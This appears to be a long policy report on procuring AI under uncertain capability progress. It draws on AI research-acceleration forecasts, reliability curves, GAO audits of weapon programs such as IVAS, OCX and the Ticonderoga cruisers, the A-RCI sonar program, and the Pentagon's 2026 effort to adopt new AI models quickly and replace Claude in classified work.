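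In the fall of 2025, OpenAI set a target of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company judged that it had met the target, which it defined as a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, it published figures showing that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. An agent can handle some tasks that take days and still fail at about half of those that take a few hours, so a manager who took the forecast to mean a dependable assistant would be disappointed even though it came true.

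Two writers disagree about the accuracy of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. In the scenario, the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time are more than 100 times as long as they were in the companies' own work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that events are several months ahead of the scenario, citing METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. Both could be right, because Naam measures the length of the tasks that AI completes in everyday research, while Mowshowitz measures the speed of the research.

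Naam's gap probably overstates the difference in ability, because staff give agents harder work as they improve, and some of that work may be impossible for anyone. But a buyer needs to know how often agents succeed at the work staff actually give them.

### Forecasts of economic use

Forecasters expect AI to progress much more slowly on jobs than on test scores. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). At the other extreme, Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of the speed-up at Anthropic, if it compounds, implies superintelligence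 within a year.

Those dates differ by more than two decades, but the panel's milestone is so demanding that a single occupation that is hard to automate would delay it. AI could change most of a ministry's work long before then. Neither date is much help to a hospital planning a records system, because the hospital needs forecasts for a handful of tasks that the panel wasn't asked about.

Spending on AI has grown faster than one might expect from the panel's dates. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But revenue reflects what customers are willing to pay, and a customer may pay for a year before finding out whether the tool saves any work.

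### Trends, breaks and leaps

The move to reasoning models in September 2024 is the clearest break in the recent record. On 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models stood about 5 points above the old line, equal to roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. The new line was also steeper, which added another 16 points over the next two years, about three times as much as the initial jump.

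A planner watching the index would have needed three months to see this break, even with the 90% range that Epoch AI drew around the old trend in hindsight. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that September, inside the range of about 127 to 138. The full o1 model scored 142.7 in December, when the top of the range was 139.

Another break may be under way, but the evidence conflicts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data. Mowshowitz gives its central estimate as about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outsiders can't check much of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence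 METR found most informative.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported the same month that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

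By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This can be consistent with the October report, because if research is getting harder, AI could be doing a large share of it and only keeping the rate of progress from falling. He may also have had newer models in mind. Until more results are public, a planner should treat a doubling of the pace as a real possibility but not as the trend.

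Most of the evidence for a speed-up also comes from models that nobody outside the companies can use. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. This matters for a long program because a single jump makes later capabilities arrive a fixed number of months early, while a faster rate makes them arrive earlier by a margin that grows each year.

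A customer tied to one supplier can see a large jump in capability even when the best model on the market is no better than before. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives Google's new model 53 points on Artificial Analysis' own index, against 30 for Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class, from more than seven months earlier. But GPT-6 Astra already had 53, so the best score available to an agency that could buy from any supplier did not change. An agency tied to Google by its cloud contract gained 12 points if it had been using the latest Flash model and 23 if it had stayed with the larger one, though only selected users had access at first.

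### When a human check becomes unnecessary

Steady progress in AI can also produce a sudden increase in the time an office saves. Suppose a caseworker needs 60 minutes to write up a case by hand, 45 minutes with an AI draft that she checks in full, and 5 minutes with an AI draft that she doesn't check. The agency lets staff stop checking once no more than 1% of drafts contain a serious fault. Even if the fault rate falls gradually, the time per case can drop from 45 minutes to 5 when that rate reaches 1%.

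| Year | Faulty drafts | Check required | Minutes saved per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | Yes | 15 |
| 2 | 4% | Yes | 15 |
| 3 | 2% | Yes | 15 |
| 4 | 1% | No | 55 |

The fault rate halves every year, but the saving stays the same for three years and then almost quadruples. This jump is a capability leap because the agency would now choose a different safeguard.

The size of the leap depends on where the agency sets the limit. If each missed fault takes ten hours to fix and 6.7% of drafts are faulty, fixing missed faults takes an average of 40 minutes per case, the same as checking. An agency that went purely by averages would stop checking at that point, and its gains would grow smoothly from zero. An agency with a 1% limit would keep checking until stopping saved 34 minutes per case, after subtracting the time spent fixing missed faults. Agencies have good reason to set such limits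 when the harm falls on an applicant rather than on them.

High reliability comes much later than a 50% success rate. In METR's fitted curve, the task length at which a model succeeds with probability p is

h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for Opus 4.6, 12 hours at 50% and a little over an hour at 80%, imply a β of about 0.6. The curve then gives about 5 minutes at 95% and 20 seconds at 99%. If the whole curve shifts at one doubling every 3.6 months, a task that the model completes half the time today will reach 80% in about a year, 95% in two and 99% in more than three.

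Those last two figures are rough. METR says it would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon, and the 80% horizon is up to twice as long under other reasonable curves. Still, when a supplier announces that AI can now do a week's work, a planner learns very little about when she can remove a check.

Reliability also varies between tasks that sound alike. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running finished models. Agents that are close to working alone in one team could therefore be years from doing so in another.

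*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) measured the gap between a model's usual and dependable performance. It used 544 questions that are easy for people, developed from questions that some model had gotten wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

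Kelly and colleagues chose questions that tend to cause models to make mistakes, so an agency shouldn't expect to lose exactly that much. But an agency deciding whether to remove a check should still run each test case several times, with small changes in wording, and count a case as passed only if every answer is right. On a single run, the five best models would appear to fail on 2% to 4% of questions, but they are unreliable on 14%.

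### How wide a range to allow

The table below expresses the uncertainty in months of progress at the present rate. In the slow case, growth in Epoch AI's index falls back to 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning. In the fast case, the whole frontier speeds up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, to 28 points a year. The last column also allows for the best model on sale being up to three months behind the trend line or up to five months ahead of it.

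| Months ahead | Slow case | Present trend | Fast case | Range to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 0 to 17 |
| 12 | 5 | 12 | 24 | 2 to 29 |
| 24 | 10 | 24 | 48 | 7 to 53 |
| 48 | 21 | 48 | 96 | 18 to 101 |

At six months, a plan has to work with the models already on sale, because nothing better may have come out. At 12 months, some improvement is likely, but a plan shouldn't depend on a particular amount. At 24 months, the best models may have advanced by anywhere from well under a year's worth of progress to more than four years' worth. At 48 months, the range is too wide to help anyone choose a system. These are working limits rather than probabilities, and a stall or an even sharper acceleration could put actual progress outside them.

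At the present rate of progress, the agency with the 1% rule would need three years to get from 8% faulty drafts to 1%. It would need 18 months in the fast case and seven years in the slow case. If its program runs for 24 months, it should budget for checkers throughout and test the fault rate often enough to notice if it can release them early.

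## What audits of US weapon programs show about slow delivery

The US Department of Defense makes some of the longest technology commitments of any buyer, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits them every year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the most expensive programs, in which the department plans to invest over $2.4 trillion. On average, a major program takes over 12 years from its start to its first usable capability. If suppliers withdrew each AI model after 12 to 16 months, an AI buyer would go through nine to twelve models in that time.

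The 12-year figure is partly a forecast. The 43 major programs that had already delivered took 11 years on average, while the 17 that had a delivery date but had not yet delivered were expected to take 12.4. All 60 average 11.4 years, so "over 12 years" describes the programs still under way better than the whole group. Those programs may take longer than expected. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (Carson, 2026) summarizes the previous year's audit, in which 24 of 30 programs still to deliver had put back their dates since their first full estimate. In the 2026 audit, only two programs officially slipped by more than a year, but eight others delayed tests or production decisions that must come before delivery. Another six had no delivery date, and GAO left them out of the average.

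### Technology that was not ready

The Pentagon also has a faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition", for prototypes and systems it expects to finish within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs GAO examined on this route started with several immature technologies.

GAO judges maturity on a nine-step scale of *technology readiness levels*. The last column of this table adds a rough equivalent, not part of the scale, for an AI tool that summarizes case files.

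| Level | What developers have shown | Equivalent for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The basic principles, and a possible use for them | A research paper suggests the method could work |
| 3 | Separate elements work in laboratory studies | A model summarizes a few short texts well |
| 4 | Basic components work together in a laboratory | A prototype reads sample files and returns summaries |
| 5 | The components work together in a simulated setting | The prototype copes with realistic invented files |
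| 6 | A prototype works in a realistic simulation | Staff try it on closed cases, away from the live system |
| 7 | A prototype works in real conditions | Caseworkers use it on live cases and the office's own computers |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | The finished tool passes checks on accuracy, security and law |
| 9 | The finished system has done its job in real operations | The tool has worked through months of normal use |

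GAO counts a technology as mature at level 7. For satellites it accepts level 6, because developers can't easily test a prototype in space. Some of the 18 programs started at level 3 or 4. Moving up one level can take several years, and it gets harder near the top. A demonstration for senior managers is at about level 4 or 5, however good the output looks.

The rating also depends on who gives it. The Army is developing a replacement for the Stinger, a short-range anti-aircraft missile. When the program office assessed the technologies itself, it found some of them less mature than its contractors had reported. Officials thought the contractors might have read the definitions of maturity more loosely. An AI buyer who relies on a supplier's word that a product is ready also risks getting one that is less mature than reported.

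Eleven programs started on the fast route without listing the technologies they depended on. The Army listed them for its XM30 combat vehicle seven years after putting the program on that route, and several turned out to be immature. The F-15EX fighter started with its technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full production within five years. GAO takes this as evidence that mature technology speeds up delivery. However, the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so its makers had less to design overall. The comparison supports buying something that already works, but it doesn't show how much time a more ambitious program would save by waiting for its technologies to mature.

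Readiness works differently for AI in two ways. First, a missile component matures only if the Pentagon pays someone to develop it, whereas an AI supplier may improve a model at its own expense within months. An agency can therefore reasonably start its data and legal work before any model is good enough, as long as its launch date doesn't depend on a model that doesn't exist yet. Second, an AI tool can move back down the readiness scale. If a supplier replaces the model in a tool that has reached level 9, the tool now has an untested part, and the agency needs to repeat at least the live trial.

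### Three expensive failures

GAO warns that programs that set requirements years in advance may deliver systems that are already obsolete, but its most prominent recent cases mostly failed for other reasons.

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was a headset that overlaid information on a soldier's view, for use in combat, rehearsal and training. The Army started the program in 2018, with Microsoft as the main contractor, at an estimated cost of $1.8 billion. Soldiers criticized version 1.0 in a field test, and the Army never field-tested version 1.1, but it still bought nearly 10,000 units of the two versions combined. An Army evaluation then reported that the headsets were difficult to wear and performed no better than the equipment soldiers already had. Version 1.2 was meant to improve comfort and low-light performance, but GAO found that it did not do enough to fix either.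 The Army will not field any of the three versions. It is putting the first two into storage, apart from some units it may use for testing, and will use 400 units of version 1.2 to help design a successor under another company, Anduril.

The stored headsets, which GAO calls obsolete, were no better than older equipment when they arrived, so the design had failed before anything newer could replace it. The Army says the successor uses the latest sensors and displays. That may be true, but newer technology doesn't explain why soldiers found the earlier headset too heavy. The Army also can't reuse the parts, because the first two versions lacked a modular design.

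In its scorecard, GAO credits the IVAS program with two good practices, collecting user feedback from the start and defining a minimum first product. Neither affected the order for 10,000 headsets, because no one was required to stop buying when soldiers gave them bad reviews.

The second program, OCX, was a new ground control system for GPS satellites. Raytheon won the contract in 2010 and was due to deliver in 2016, according to DefenseScoop (2026). That year, costs rose so far that the law required the Pentagon to report them to Congress, and the program continued for another decade. When the Space Force accepted the software in July 2025, it had to grant several waivers, and the software still could not keep the satellites' clocks accurate enough. Later tests with the rest of the GPS network found problems that would have put existing services at risk, according to the U.S. Space Force's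 *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026). The Pentagon canceled OCX on 17 April 2026. In Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing insurmountable challenges* (2026), Raytheon's parent company, RTX, said that Raytheon had delivered the system in 2025 and had supported it since.

GAO reports a cost of more than $7 billion over 13 years of development, while the Space Force reports $6.27 billion up to January 2026. GAO's annual assessment adjusts costs for inflation, which may explain part of the difference.

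This was mostly an engineering failure. The requirement still stands, and the Space Force now intends to meet it by upgrading the old control system. In the meantime, GAO notes, satellites already in orbit can't use some of their most advanced functions. But obsolescence played some part. OCX was due in 2016, and because it was so late, the Space Force had spent ten years improving the old system, which made that system a stronger alternative. In the fall of 2025, the Space Force compared the work left on OCX with the work needed to upgrade the old system further, and found OCX much riskier.

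The third case is the Navy's Ticonderoga-class cruisers, large warships that coordinate the air defense of aircraft carrier groups. In 2012 the Navy decided to retire seven of them to save money, but Congress refused and paid for modernization instead. The Navy then planned to give 11 cruisers new combat systems and five more years of service. It spent about $3.7 billion modernizing seven of the 11, according to GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2024). That included $1.84 billion for four ships that it retired before they could deploy again. None of the other three will gain the full five years, although in November 2024 the Navy postponed their retirement to fiscal year 2030.

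The ships were in worse condition than the Navy realized. It had put off maintenance in the 2000s because it needed them at sea, and canceled more between 2011 and 2014 because it expected to retire them. Once a ship entered the program, the Navy cut its crew from about 350 to 45, so equipment decayed with few people on board to notice. The Navy made over 9,000 changes to the contracts, and each took an average of 47 days to process before the extra work could begin. Some of the work was also poor. One contractor tried to seal leaks around a sonar dome with plastic wrap, super glue and a sealant sold on television, and the dome failed 13 more tests over eight months.

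The Navy mainly gave cost and the ships' condition as its reasons for retiring the four cruisers, so the problem was failed repairs rather than an obsolete design. Navy officials also told GAO that they saw little value in the cruisers and that destroyers were more capable, but GAO found that the modernized cruisers were comparable to one of the Navy's recent types of destroyer. The requirement for the cruisers is also open to question, because Congress had ordered the Navy to keep ships that it did not want.

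Giving up on the four ships may still have been right. In 2022 the Navy estimated that one of them, USS Cowpens, needed another $88 million and three more years. The Navy could not recover the money it had already spent, so it only had to decide whether the ship's remaining service was worth the further $88 million and the wait. That was hard to judge because the officials in charge of the daily work had not calculated how much was left to do.

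The cruisers and OCX also show two ways to treat an old system while its replacement is uncertain. The Navy stopped maintaining ships it expected to lose, and paid heavily when the plan changed. The Space Force kept improving its old control system, so GPS continued to work when OCX failed. An agency that keeps its old process running until an AI tool works should include the upkeep in the AI program's cost.

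### Why nobody stopped sooner

In its June 2026 report on waste, GAO describes how programs "fail slow". A program needs a *business case*, a judgment that the available technology, design knowledge, money and time are enough to meet the users' need. The Pentagon's budget process requires long-range funding before anyone fully understands the business case. Officials may lose the money to another program if they don't commit it quickly, so they award large development contracts early. They then measure success by how much they spend rather than by what they deliver.

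They also fix the requirements at the start, along with the cost and schedule they will use to judge progress. For the first few years, a program can pass its reviews based on documents and promises. When costs eventually rise, managers usually keep the program going by ordering fewer units, dropping some functions or accepting a faulty system late. Managers don't routinely have to decide whether to continue, so stopping requires someone senior to admit failure. Adner and Levinthal saw the same problem in companies that could not let their options lapse. Signing a large contract early makes the problem worse because it removes most of the points at which stopping would save money.

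Delays also make further delays more likely. When the Air Force's new KC-46 tanker aircraft ran late, it had to spend more to keep 40- or 50-year-old tankers flying, which left less money to fix the new ones. Contracts can also reward late delivery. The F-35 fighter program paid its contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery, but they could deliver up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee.

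Culture and budget rules can't fully explain what happened with the cruisers, because the Navy tried to stop the program before it began and Congress overruled it. A manager in a government department may also lack the power to use an off-ramp, however clearly the plan describes it.

### What GAO recommends from companies

GAO contrasts these programs with companies known for developing products quickly. Those companies review each product's business case at least every six months, reassessing what users need, what the product should be, what it is worth to the company and when it should be ready. They start with a *minimum viable product*, the smallest version that customers would find useful, and add to it later. If a technology isn't ready, they drop it from the current version and develop it separately. They release the largest sums only after validating the first version's design.

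The last of these rules would have helped the Army most. If the Army had held back the money for mass production until soldiers approved the headset in the field, it would have had a few hundred unwanted units rather than nearly 10,000.

Frequent reviews limit how long a failing program can run unnoticed. Suppose a program spends £2 million a year and stops being justified at a random time. If it is reviewed every six months, it will run for another three months on average and spend £500,000 before anyone has to decide whether to continue it. If it is reviewed every three years, those averages rise to 18 months and £3 million. These figures assume that the reviewers notice the problem and have the authority to act.

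Six-monthly reviews suit AI reasonably well. OpenAI's notice period is long enough that a customer would hold a review before a model is shut down. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, so the notice and the shutdown could both fall between two reviews. A withdrawal notice should therefore prompt a separate review.

Most weapon programs have adopted only some of these practices. Of 48 programs GAO checked, 45 collect or plan to collect user feedback, but only 13 have or plan a formal agreement that keeps users involved. Sixteen have or plan a minimum product that meets GAO's definition.

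Some managers have good reasons not to start with a minimum version or use a modular design. The team replacing the Stinger told GAO that every function of a missile is essential, so it can't have a minimum version. Another Army team plans to build only four batteries of a missile launcher and doubts that a modular design would pay for itself over so few. Most AI tools are easier to divide. An asylum tool, for example, can start with one kind of interview in one office.

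A modular design is not enough by itself, either. OCX had one, according to GAO's scorecard, and its developers also used a modern method, building software in small steps. But they were still working toward fixed requirements, and they told GAO that defining a minimum product so late would be a step backward. The Space Force's acting head of acquisition later blamed "all or nothing" deliveries.

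### A sonar system designed for replacement

The US Navy's submarine sonar program, Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion (A-RCI), dealt with rapid change much better. COTS, or "commercial off-the-shelf", means products that anyone can buy. In the mid-1990s, the Navy saw that it was about to lose its lead in underwater listening because foreign submarines had become much quieter (Boudreau, 2006, *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion Case Study*). Building a new sonar from scratch would have taken many years, so the Navy kept its submarines' existing sensors and replaced the computers that processed the sound with commercial ones. The design let the Navy change hardware and software separately.

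*The A-RCI Process* (Johnson, 2004) says the program was based on three beliefs: that competition between ideas produces better products for less money, that the commercial market already sells cheap and powerful processors, and that crews at sea can quickly report what works. The Navy could therefore use progress the computer industry had paid for, much as an AI buyer benefits from AI companies' research spending.

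The Navy also set the dates of its upgrades in advance. At first it planned new software every year and new hardware every two years. By 2010 the software was on a two-year cycle as well, according to a report on the sonar by DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. The two-year interval for hardware was a compromise, according to an article from the Naval Submarine League. Commercial computer parts stay on sale for only about 18 months, so a much longer cycle would leave the Navy trying to buy parts that nobody makes. But evaluating new parts and adapting the software to them costs too much to do every year.

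A-RCI began with one type of sonar on one class of submarine, and the Navy later extended it to all the sonars on all its attack submarines. A University of Maryland case study (2013) credits it with significant savings and improvements in performance. Because A-RCI was already a well-known success before it was studied, these accounts can't show how often such programs work. Still, the Navy kept the approach for many years and across several classes of submarine, which it probably would not have done if each upgrade had been as hard as the first installation. In Tewari's model, the sonar had a high upgrade capture.

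In the early years of the A-RCI sonar program, new versions came out so quickly that the Navy sent submarines to sea with sonar it had not adequately tested. Testers found that one version's sonar for navigating under ice worked but was not suitable for service because of problems with reliability, maintenance, crew training and documentation. The Navy later made testing more efficient by combining some sonar tests with those of other programs, according to DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial Off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)*. An organization that replaces its AI models faster will have the same problem unless it also tests them faster.

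The sonar program is a good pattern for an AI system in most respects. An agency can keep its records, test cases and connections to other software, as the Navy kept its sensors, and plan to replace the model at fixed intervals. But it has less freedom to choose the interval. A sonar processor keeps working after the manufacturer stops selling it, so the Navy could skip an upgrade if it had to. An agency that rents its AI model can't skip one, so it needs to budget for a replacement about every 12 to 16 months.

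### How far these lessons apply to AI

GAO chooses programs for its annual assessment largely because they are expensive, so programs that went badly over budget are more likely to be included than cheap ones that finished quickly. Ships and missiles also take years to build even when nothing goes wrong. The 12-year average is therefore no guide to how long an office will need to install an AI tool, and the Home Office's two years are a better starting point.

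The evidence for the recommended practices has a similar weakness. GAO chose 14 companies based on their rankings, awards, reputation for innovation, finances and industry, and did not compare them with companies that had failed. If unsuccessful companies also review their business cases every six months, the reviews don't explain the others' success. GAO also didn't test whether six months is better than three or twelve. The case for testing with users before a large purchase is stronger, because what happened without it can be traced step by step in IVAS. Companies can also drop an unprofitable product, an option the Space Force doesn't have with GPS.

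The audits give only limited support for the expectation that software is easier to fix than hardware. A supplier can correct a faulty program after delivery but can't make a headset lighter with an update, and an agency that rents an AI tool by the month loses less if it stops using it. Yet OCX was mainly a software program, and it ran longer and cost more than IVAS. It also had to control satellites that people around the world depend on, so it had to meet a standard of reliability that few AI tools face. The closer an AI system comes to controlling something that must not fail, the more its schedule is likely to resemble that of OCX.

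### How earlier speed reforms turned out

The fast route was a reform meant to shorten delivery times, but GAO sees growing evidence that programs on it don't deliver usable systems any faster. Four programs joined the route at the fielding stage, which is meant for systems that are nearly ready, and only one has fully moved into production. The Air Force used the route to start fitting new engines to its B-52 bombers, and now expects a first capability 14 years after starting. The Navy ended work on an air-launched hypersonic missile early, without delivering anything.

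A deadline can also reduce testing. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* reports that the Air Force cut the planned flight tests of its hypersonic cruise missile from seven to five. Even with fewer tests, officials told GAO that the schedule had "effectively zero margin" and that one serious failure would probably prevent them from finishing the remaining tests within five years.

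The reform set a five-year limit but did not require programs to begin with mature technology. Many programs used the fast route to develop immature technology because the Pentagon had no good alternative for doing so. GAO now recommends that programs start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The Pentagon has agreed, but its agreement has led to little action in the past. It has made almost none of the changes to acquisition policy that GAO recommended in 2022, 2023 and 2024 to make programs develop in short cycles.

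In November 2025 the Pentagon announced another overhaul, which GAO says is too recent to judge. Its success will depend partly on having enough staff, a concern GAO has also examined for AI oversight. Of the 48 weapon programs, 37 reported staff cuts. One lost 38% of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of those who left. Frequent reviews and faster upgrades take more staff time, and the Pentagon's 2026 rules for adopting new AI models quickly will add to that work.

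## The Pentagon's attempt to replace AI models quickly

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered the Pentagon to arrange to put the newest AI models into use within 30 days of their public release. The order is part of an AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department takes over a decade to deliver a major weapon. Seven weeks after the memorandum, it had to start removing the only AI model it used for classified work, so its experience this year covers both routine upgrades and a forced change of supplier.

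### The January memorandum

Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told its Chief Digital and AI Office to agree with suppliers on a delivery schedule that allows deployment within 30 days, and to make this a primary criterion for future model purchases. He set no penalty for models that take longer.

The memorandum also addresses common causes of delay. Managers who buy AI must require a modular design, with interfaces and documentation that let an outside company connect a new part without the main contractor's help. The teams running seven flagship projects must show their progress to senior officials every month and give a first demonstration within six months. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive requirements, including those on testing, certification and contracting, unless they are set by statute.

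One of the seven projects is GenAI.mil, a website where the department's three million staff can use commercial AI models. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department has cleared it for sensitive but unclassified documents. It is the easiest place for an outsider to check whether the department follows the 30-day rule, because the department announces new models there.

### How long new models took to arrive

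| Model or product | Start of the wait | Available on GenAI.mil | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Public release, February 2026 | Late April | About 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Public release, 9 July | Not yet on 31 August | More than 7 weeks |
| ChatGPT, first version | Announcement, 9 February | 31 August | 29 weeks |
| Grok, first version | Announcement, December 2025 | 31 August | About 36 weeks |

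The 30-day rule applies to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, and the department missed the deadline for both. The ChatGPT and Grok rows show how long it took to add a new supplier.

Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, gives the eight-week figure for Gemini in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). She presents it as an achievement, although it is nearly twice the 30-day limit. Defense staff had already used a preview of the model for several weeks, so the department came closer to the limit if a preview counts as deployment.

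OpenAI unveiled GPT-5.6 at the end of June but held back the public release while the US government reviewed the model, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI shares update on GPT-5.6 availability after holding back release*. Yet when ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil on 31 August, staff got GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Terra promised "soon" (DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Part of the delay may have been outside the department's control. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced the model's arrival on Amazon's cloud for US government customers on 24 August, 46 days after the public release. An agency using that cloud would have missed a 30-day limit even if it had approved the model instantly.

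The newest model on offer may not be the supplier's best, either. A source at OpenAI told DefenseScoop that Terra was the company's most advanced model, but Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* that OpenAI's flagship is Sol and that Terra is a lower-cost option for everyday use.

New suppliers took much longer than new versions. OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. In June one of its officials expected a launch in early July, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*, but staff didn't get it until the end of August. The department had promised Grok for "early 2026", but in February Breaking Defense (2026) wrote as if it had been on the platform since just before Christmas. Planners should measure a supplier's delivery time up to the day staff can log in.

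A former defense official who took part in this work called it "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The department has to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask of it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the protected environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. Much of this work should carry over when the same supplier releases a new version, which may be why Gemini's upgrade took 8 weeks and ChatGPT's first installation took 29. But the companies also work differently, and Dahut says Google can get approval faster because it runs its government service on its commercial cloud rather than in separate data centers.

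The extra weeks probably made little difference in capability. Epoch AI's index of the frontier rises about 14 points a year, so a model that arrives after eight weeks instead of 30 days leaves its users about one point further behind. An agency with no other model would fall nearly eight points behind during a 29-week wait, but the Pentagon had Gemini in the meantime.

### What users got

Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil by September, and about 500,000 of them seemed to use it nearly every day. These numbers matter within the department because Hegseth ordered that future funding should depend mainly on measures of use and of effect on missions. Use is much easier to count, and managers can raise it by ordering staff to use the tool. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified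 AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff may not bring in any work they haven't run through AI at least once. Their visits to GenAI.mil count as use whether or not the tool helped.

The evidence of benefit is mostly examples that the department picked. A user at Navy Recruiting Command built a database in three months that would otherwise have taken several years. It should save ten weeks of labor a year. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early reviews were mixed, and that some people questioned whether the platform was better than the military's earlier tools, such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT.

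Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer accomplishes as much as four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, and the reasons given had little to do with the age of the models. The official said that GenAI.mil had no API, the connection that lets other software send requests to a model, and couldn't work inside the official's email. The official also couldn't build agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Staff had built more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April, so the official may have meant agents that can act in other programs. The 30-day rule measures only how new the model is, and a newer model in the same chat window wouldn't add the missing functions.

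### Removing Claude from classified work

Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified settings (Fortune, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, recalled a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realized how dependent they were on one supplier. The military was using Claude in combat through Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used it to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran.

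Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Within days, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a step that also barred military contractors from using its products. A California court ruled against the government in August, but a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law on 25 September, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

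The Pentagon found new suppliers quickly. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the break (Fortune, 2026). In April, Google agreed to let the military use Gemini in classified settings (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). On 1 May, the department raised the number of companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

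Moving the work took longer. On 10 September, just after the six months ran out, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. All the work on Maven had moved months earlier. Michael didn't specify whether he meant 90% of systems, users or tasks. If the department moved the easiest systems first, the remaining 10% could take much more than 10% of the effort.

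Other accounts are less positive. In March, staff and contractors told Reuters that they considered Claude better than the alternatives. Some were delaying the switch, and others were preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute ended (Air Force Times, 2026). In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. But the reports they cite on its struggle to remove Claude date from March, so they don't contradict Michael's figure from September.

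Michael's evidence on quality is weak too. He said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster, but he was in charge of the move and was passing on other people's opinions. If the department had stopped updating Claude when the ban began, those users were comparing a new model with an old one. The department likely moved most of the work within about six months, but it is unknown whether the new models do it as well.

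### Which costs came from switching and which from politics

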